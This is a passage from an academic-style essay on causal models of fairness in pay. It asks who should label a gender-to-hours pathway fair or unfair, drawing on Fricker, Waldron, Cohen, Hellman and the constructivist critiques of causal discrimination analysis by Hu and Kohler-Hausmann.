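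Rahmattalabi and Xiang propose examining one decision-maker from the moment it perceives a person's gender. They treat anything settled before that moment as legitimate background, while anything later may reflect how the decision-maker treated the person. If the decision-maker is a firm, the hours a woman worked in her last job would be background, but the hours the firm's own managers gave her would not. The proposal fits the idea of accountability well, but someone still has to make a moral choice about where to start. Rahmattalabi and Xiang acknowledge that an analyst who chooses a later starting point cannot detect earlier discrimination. An operator who is free to choose that point can therefore excuse much of a causal path without labelling it fair or unfair.

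### The people affected

The people whose pay is at stake may know about harms that the firm has never recorded. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes two ways such knowledge gets lost. In testimonial injustice, listeners believe a speaker less than they should because of prejudice. In hermeneutical injustice, people cannot make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society has no concept for it.

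Fricker's best-known example of the second kind is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly molested her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had no accepted name for what had happened, so she gave "personal reasons", and the authorities rejected her claim. The term "sexual harassment" came into use after Wood and other women compared their experiences.

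A pay dataset can contain the same mistake. If a woman cuts her hours to avoid a manager who harasses her, the table shows 35 hours, just as it does for someone who wants more free time. Her account can supply the missing reason if somebody asks for it and believes her.

Some writers would give such groups decision-making power as well as consulting them. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Iris Marion Young proposed that oppressed groups should have a veto over policies that affect them directly, and gave women's control over reproductive policy as an example. By analogy, women at the firm could veto a decision to label the hours path fair.

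Women at the firm may disagree with one another. A woman who works 40 hours and spends much of her pay on childcare may think she has earned the higher rate. If any one woman can veto a path, hardly any path will be allowed. If the veto belongs to women as a group, they need a way of voting, and the problems of combining votes return. It is also unclear who counts as affected. Men on 35 hours lose the same $2 an hour, and men on 40 hours may lose money if the firm pays for a change by cutting the higher rate.

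Affected people also have a stake in the decision. A woman on 35 hours stands to gain at least $70 a week if the firm abandons the lower rate, while the firm stands to gain by keeping it. Self-interest is therefore a reason not to give anyone sole control, and it applies to the operator at least as strongly as to affected people.

Fricker's work supports a weaker right than a veto. Her remedies are mostly virtues in the listener, such as correcting for prejudice when judging whether to believe someone, and they do not require the listener to hand over the decision. For a path-labelling tool, this suggests that workers should be able to add a mechanism to the graph, give evidence for it and require the firm to answer before it settles the label. That would help the woman with the abusive manager even if most of her colleagues thought the path was fair.

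### Public procedures

An employee has to live with the label a payroll manager gives a causal pathway, whether or not she agrees with it. Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people who need a common rule but disagree about justice should settle it by a procedure that gives each of them an equal say. On this view, a legislature has a better claim than any payroll manager to decide whether employers may reward long hours, even if the manager has thought harder about it.

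Public bodies can also do things that users of the tool cannot. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a mathematical definition of fairness can be used to check how a decision-maker distributes the available options, but not whether those options are acceptable. In pretrial decisions, for example, a court could help defendants turn up by sending text reminders or paying for childcare, instead of only choosing between release and detention. In the pay case, a user of D-BIAS can change only the records, while a government can fund nurseries or change parental leave, and so alter the hours women can work.

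A statute can establish who has to justify what, even though public procedures are usually criticized as slow and general and cannot anticipate what a handover costs in one firm. European Union law already forbids employers to treat part-time staff worse than comparable full-time staff solely because they work part-time, unless there are objective grounds. Under this rule, the $150 is allowed because pay may be proportional to hours, but the firm must justify the $70. A single label of "fair" or "unfair" for the whole path could not treat the two amounts differently.

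A firm can also adopt some features of a public procedure without waiting for a legislature. Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed such a scheme in *Limits to Health Care* (1997) for insurers that decide which treatments to cover. The insurer must publish its decisions and reasons, rely only on reasons that people seeking fair terms would accept as relevant, and allow appeals, and someone must enforce these requirements. Under this scheme, the firm would have to publish its claim that short shifts cost $2 an hour in handovers, and a worker could appeal with figures showing that they cost 50 cents. This might take weeks instead of years. But the firm would still make the first decision and write the rules for appeals, so the procedure would have less democratic authority than a law.

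### Letting a moral theory settle it

If a moral theory could show whether the hours path is fair, it would matter less who applied the label. One candidate is luck egalitarianism. G. A. Cohen argued in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989) that egalitarians should aim to eliminate disadvantages for which people are not responsible. Deborah Hellman offers a different test in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018). Someone compounds an injustice if they treat its victim worse because of an effect of that injustice. One of Hellman's examples is an insurer that charges a battered woman more because her partner's violence makes a claim more likely. The insurer did not cause the violence, but it has a reason not to add to the harm.

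The two tests can disagree about women who work the same hours:

| Why she works 35 hours | Is she responsible for it? | Would the firm compound an injustice? |
|---|---|---|
| She wants more free time | Yes, so the path is fair | No |
| Her child has a chronic illness | No, so the path is unfair | No, unless someone has wronged her |
| Her manager gives the long shifts to men | No, so the path is unfair | Yes |
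| Her husband refuses to do his share of the caring | Disputed, because she could refuse too | Yes, if his refusal is unjust |

They can also differ on amounts. Without the extra caring, the woman on $980 would work 39 hours, qualify for the higher rate and earn $1,170. If she isn't responsible for the extra caring, the whole $190 she loses is unjust under Cohen's principle. Other reasons can outweigh Hellman's duty. Paying people only for the hours they work is a strong one, so a firm that followed Hellman would probably keep the $150 difference and have more trouble defending the $70.

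Elizabeth Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) contains two objections to luck egalitarianism that apply directly to this path. People who look after children or sick relatives often choose to do so, and the theory then seems to leave them with the cost of work that everyone depends on. The theory also requires somebody to investigate whether people deserve their disadvantages, which can be intrusive and insulting, for example if a firm asked every woman on short hours to explain her home life. Luck egalitarians can answer that theirs is a theory of what society owes people, and that a tax-funded allowance for carers could repay the $190 without any inquiry by employers, but then the firm can no longer use the theory to decide how to label the path.

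Hellman's test avoids this because it concerns what the firm itself does. Its weakness is that it needs a prior account of which inequalities are unjust. If women do more of the caring because of social pressure and no particular person has wronged them, people will disagree about whether there is an injustice to compound. They will also disagree about how much weight the duty should have. Both tests depend on facts about why women work shorter hours, but the firm's data would look the same for every row of the table above. Whoever applies the label can use a theory to work out what to ask, but someone still has to choose the theory, find the facts and judge the hard cases.

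### Whether gender and hours are separate things

All these proposals assume that gender and hours are separate things and that one affects the other. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) reject this assumption. They argue against modularity, the condition that each arrow in a causal graph stands for a distinct mechanism, so that changing one leaves the others unchanged. D-BIAS relies on modularity when it deletes gender → hours and keeps the rest of the graph.

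Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the problem with religion. Suppose a graph has arrows from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass and to believing that the Pope is infallible. If the arrows were modular, every Catholic could attend a synagogue on Saturdays instead, and "Catholic" would still mean what it means now. One Catholic can skip Mass, but Mass and the papacy are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so they are not separate effects of it. The relation is constitutive, just as hydrogen atoms are part of a water molecule and do not cause it.

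They argue that sex and race are similar. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is being irrational and unkind, but this lacks the particular wrong of sex discrimination because earlobes have no social significance. If society also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would start to look like discrimination. The patterns that a causal graph shows as effects of sex are therefore part of what makes it wrong to act on sex. An analyst who removes them all to isolate a direct effect is left with a trait that, like attached earlobes, has no social significance.

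The same reasoning applies to pay. In a society that expects women to do the caring, that expectation is part of what it means to be a woman. Deleting the gender → hours arrow means asking what women would earn if they worked men's hours and nothing else about being a woman changed. But employers' expectations of mothers rest partly on the hours mothers work now, so it is unclear what "nothing else" could mean. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose that researchers draw constitutive diagrams, which show the social facts that make up a category, and then argue about which ways of acting on those facts are wrong.

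Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) applies a related criticism to path labels themselves. In the earlier example of the Black student with a grade average of 3.7, an analyst who wants to undo the effect of race on grades still has to choose which racial gap to correct for. His white counterpart would have a 3.9 based on the gap at the student's own school, or a 3.82 based on the national gap. Both gaps are real, so the analyst cannot use causal facts to choose between them.

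The same difficulty arises with working hours. Correcting the woman's 35 hours by the firm's average gap of 5 hours gives 40. If the gap among parents is 9 hours, using that gap instead gives 44. Two people who both call the path unfair could still disagree about which gap to use, so whoever has authority over the label also needs authority over the size of the correction.

The essay also argues that labelling paths as fair or unfair adds nothing to a judgement about outcomes, because people keep the labels if they consider the outcome fair and change them if they don't. It suggests that it would be simpler to start by asking what outcomes a just procedure would produce. People are tempted to adjust labels in this way, as the earlier section on motivated choices showed, but the essay underrates what a judgement about a path can do. A firm that says it must not pay people less per hour for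 working short weeks has given a reason that also applies to promotions and bonuses, and others can hold the firm to it. A target for the pay gap does not identify which rule to change.

In a later article, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) accept that empirical tests of discrimination are possible, but object that researchers rarely state the theory of race or the theory of fair treatment on which such tests rest. Many studies of prosecutors, for example, try to isolate the effect of perceiving a defendant as Black by holding criminal record and social class constant. If perceiving someone as Black includes forming beliefs about their class, this removes part of the effect that the researchers say they are measuring. They can defend holding class constant by arguing that a prosecutor may fairly act on it, but that is a moral argument,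 and the technical language hides it. In an April 2026 talk, *Racial difference and difference-making*, Hu again argued that scholars define race partly by social differences, yet have to hold other things equal to test whether race is a cause.

### Replies from defenders of causal methods

One reply is to ask what the perception of gender causes, rather than what gender itself causes. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) treats experiments that vary the names on job applications as interventions on one aspect of race, such as how employers perceive it. Rahmattalabi and Xiang take a similar approach. This works best for a single decision-maker at a known moment, but it leaves out whatever happened earlier in a person's life, just as changing the name on a CV does.

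Weinberger (2023) also makes this objection in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* and offers another account. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers CVs with stereotypically Black or white names, and those with white names received 50% more callbacks. Weinberger argues that the name matters because it reliably signals race. Similarly, a researcher can test whether buyers pay more for authentic paintings by listing a genuine painting as a forgery and seeing what they offer. The researcher doesn't have to turn a forgery into an original, and authenticity is still more than its signals. Race can likewise be a social construct without being identical to the names and other signs by which people recognize it.

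Weinberger admits that the method has limits. In 2017, academics restaged a debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump with the genders reversed, and many in the audience disliked the male "Clinton" more than they had disliked the original. Gender could still have had an effect, because people read the same smile differently in a man and a woman. A fairer test would have to change the smile too, and then perhaps every other gesture. Weinberger concludes that claims about discrimination have no clear causal meaning when it is unclear where these changes should stop.

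In the pay case, a researcher could show managers identical files for a worker on 35 hours, some with a man's name and some with a woman's, and ask what rate they would set. This tests the direct path well, but to test the hours path, the researcher would also have to change the hours, the caring duties behind them and how managers interpret an early departure. That would make the test much more like the debate example than the CV one. Weinberger's defence therefore works best for direct paths, which D-BIAS does not leave to the user's judgement.

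Weinberger also explains that giving up causal claims altogether would remove a distinction the law relies on. Employers may generally, as a legal matter, reject applicants because they dislike them, but not because of their race. If nobody can distinguish changing a person's race from changing everything about them, the law cannot distinguish these two reasons for rejection either.

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) accept that race and gender may consist partly of the supposed mediators, and argue that causal modeling can handle this by using two models at different levels of detail. If a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object, it is true both that it pecked because the object was crimson and that it pecked because the object was red. Changing the object from red to blue also changes its shade, but this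 causes no confusion as long as "red" and "crimson" belong to different models. Similarly, one model can contain gender and pay, while a more detailed one contains names, caring duties, hours and pay. A rule called an alignment states which combinations of details count as which gender.

The simpler model is a faithful summary only if all the detailed changes that count as the same change of gender have about the same effect on the outcome. The pay example fails this test if hours are part of gender. Changing only the name on the woman's file doesn't affect her pay, because the firm pays men and women by the same rule, but changing both her name and her hours alters it by $220. An analyst has to decide which of these counts as changing her gender, which is very nearly the same as deciding whether the hours path is fair.

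Mossé and colleagues concede that the choice is partly moral. They discuss an imaginary study in which a man and a woman attend job interviews in the same skirt and make-up. The study holds everything except gender constant, but few people would accept it as a fair test, because the same clothes mean different things on the two applicants. They argue that their method makes such choices explicit, so others can challenge them. This answers the claim that causal models cannot represent discrimination, but it does not settle who should make the choices.

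Two further replies offer more limited defenses. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses backtracking counterfactuals, which do not need modularity because they trace a different outcome back to different starting conditions instead of altering one variable in isolation. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race* (2022) argues that an estimated effect of race is useful as the start of a search for the various mechanisms of racism, which policies can then target. On that view, the $220 is a reason for a user to investigate shifts, childcare and pay rules before labeling the path.

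The constructivist challenge is much stronger against some arrows than others. It is hard to say what it would mean to remove the influence of gender on hours and leave everything else unchanged. The arrow from hours to pay is different because it represents a rule the firm wrote. The firm could pay everyone $30 an hour from next week, and the woman on 35 hours would earn $1,050 instead of $980. We can judge whether the firm should do so without imagining her as a man or working out how many hours she would have worked as one. Yet this is the arrow that Ghai and Mueller kept in the income data.
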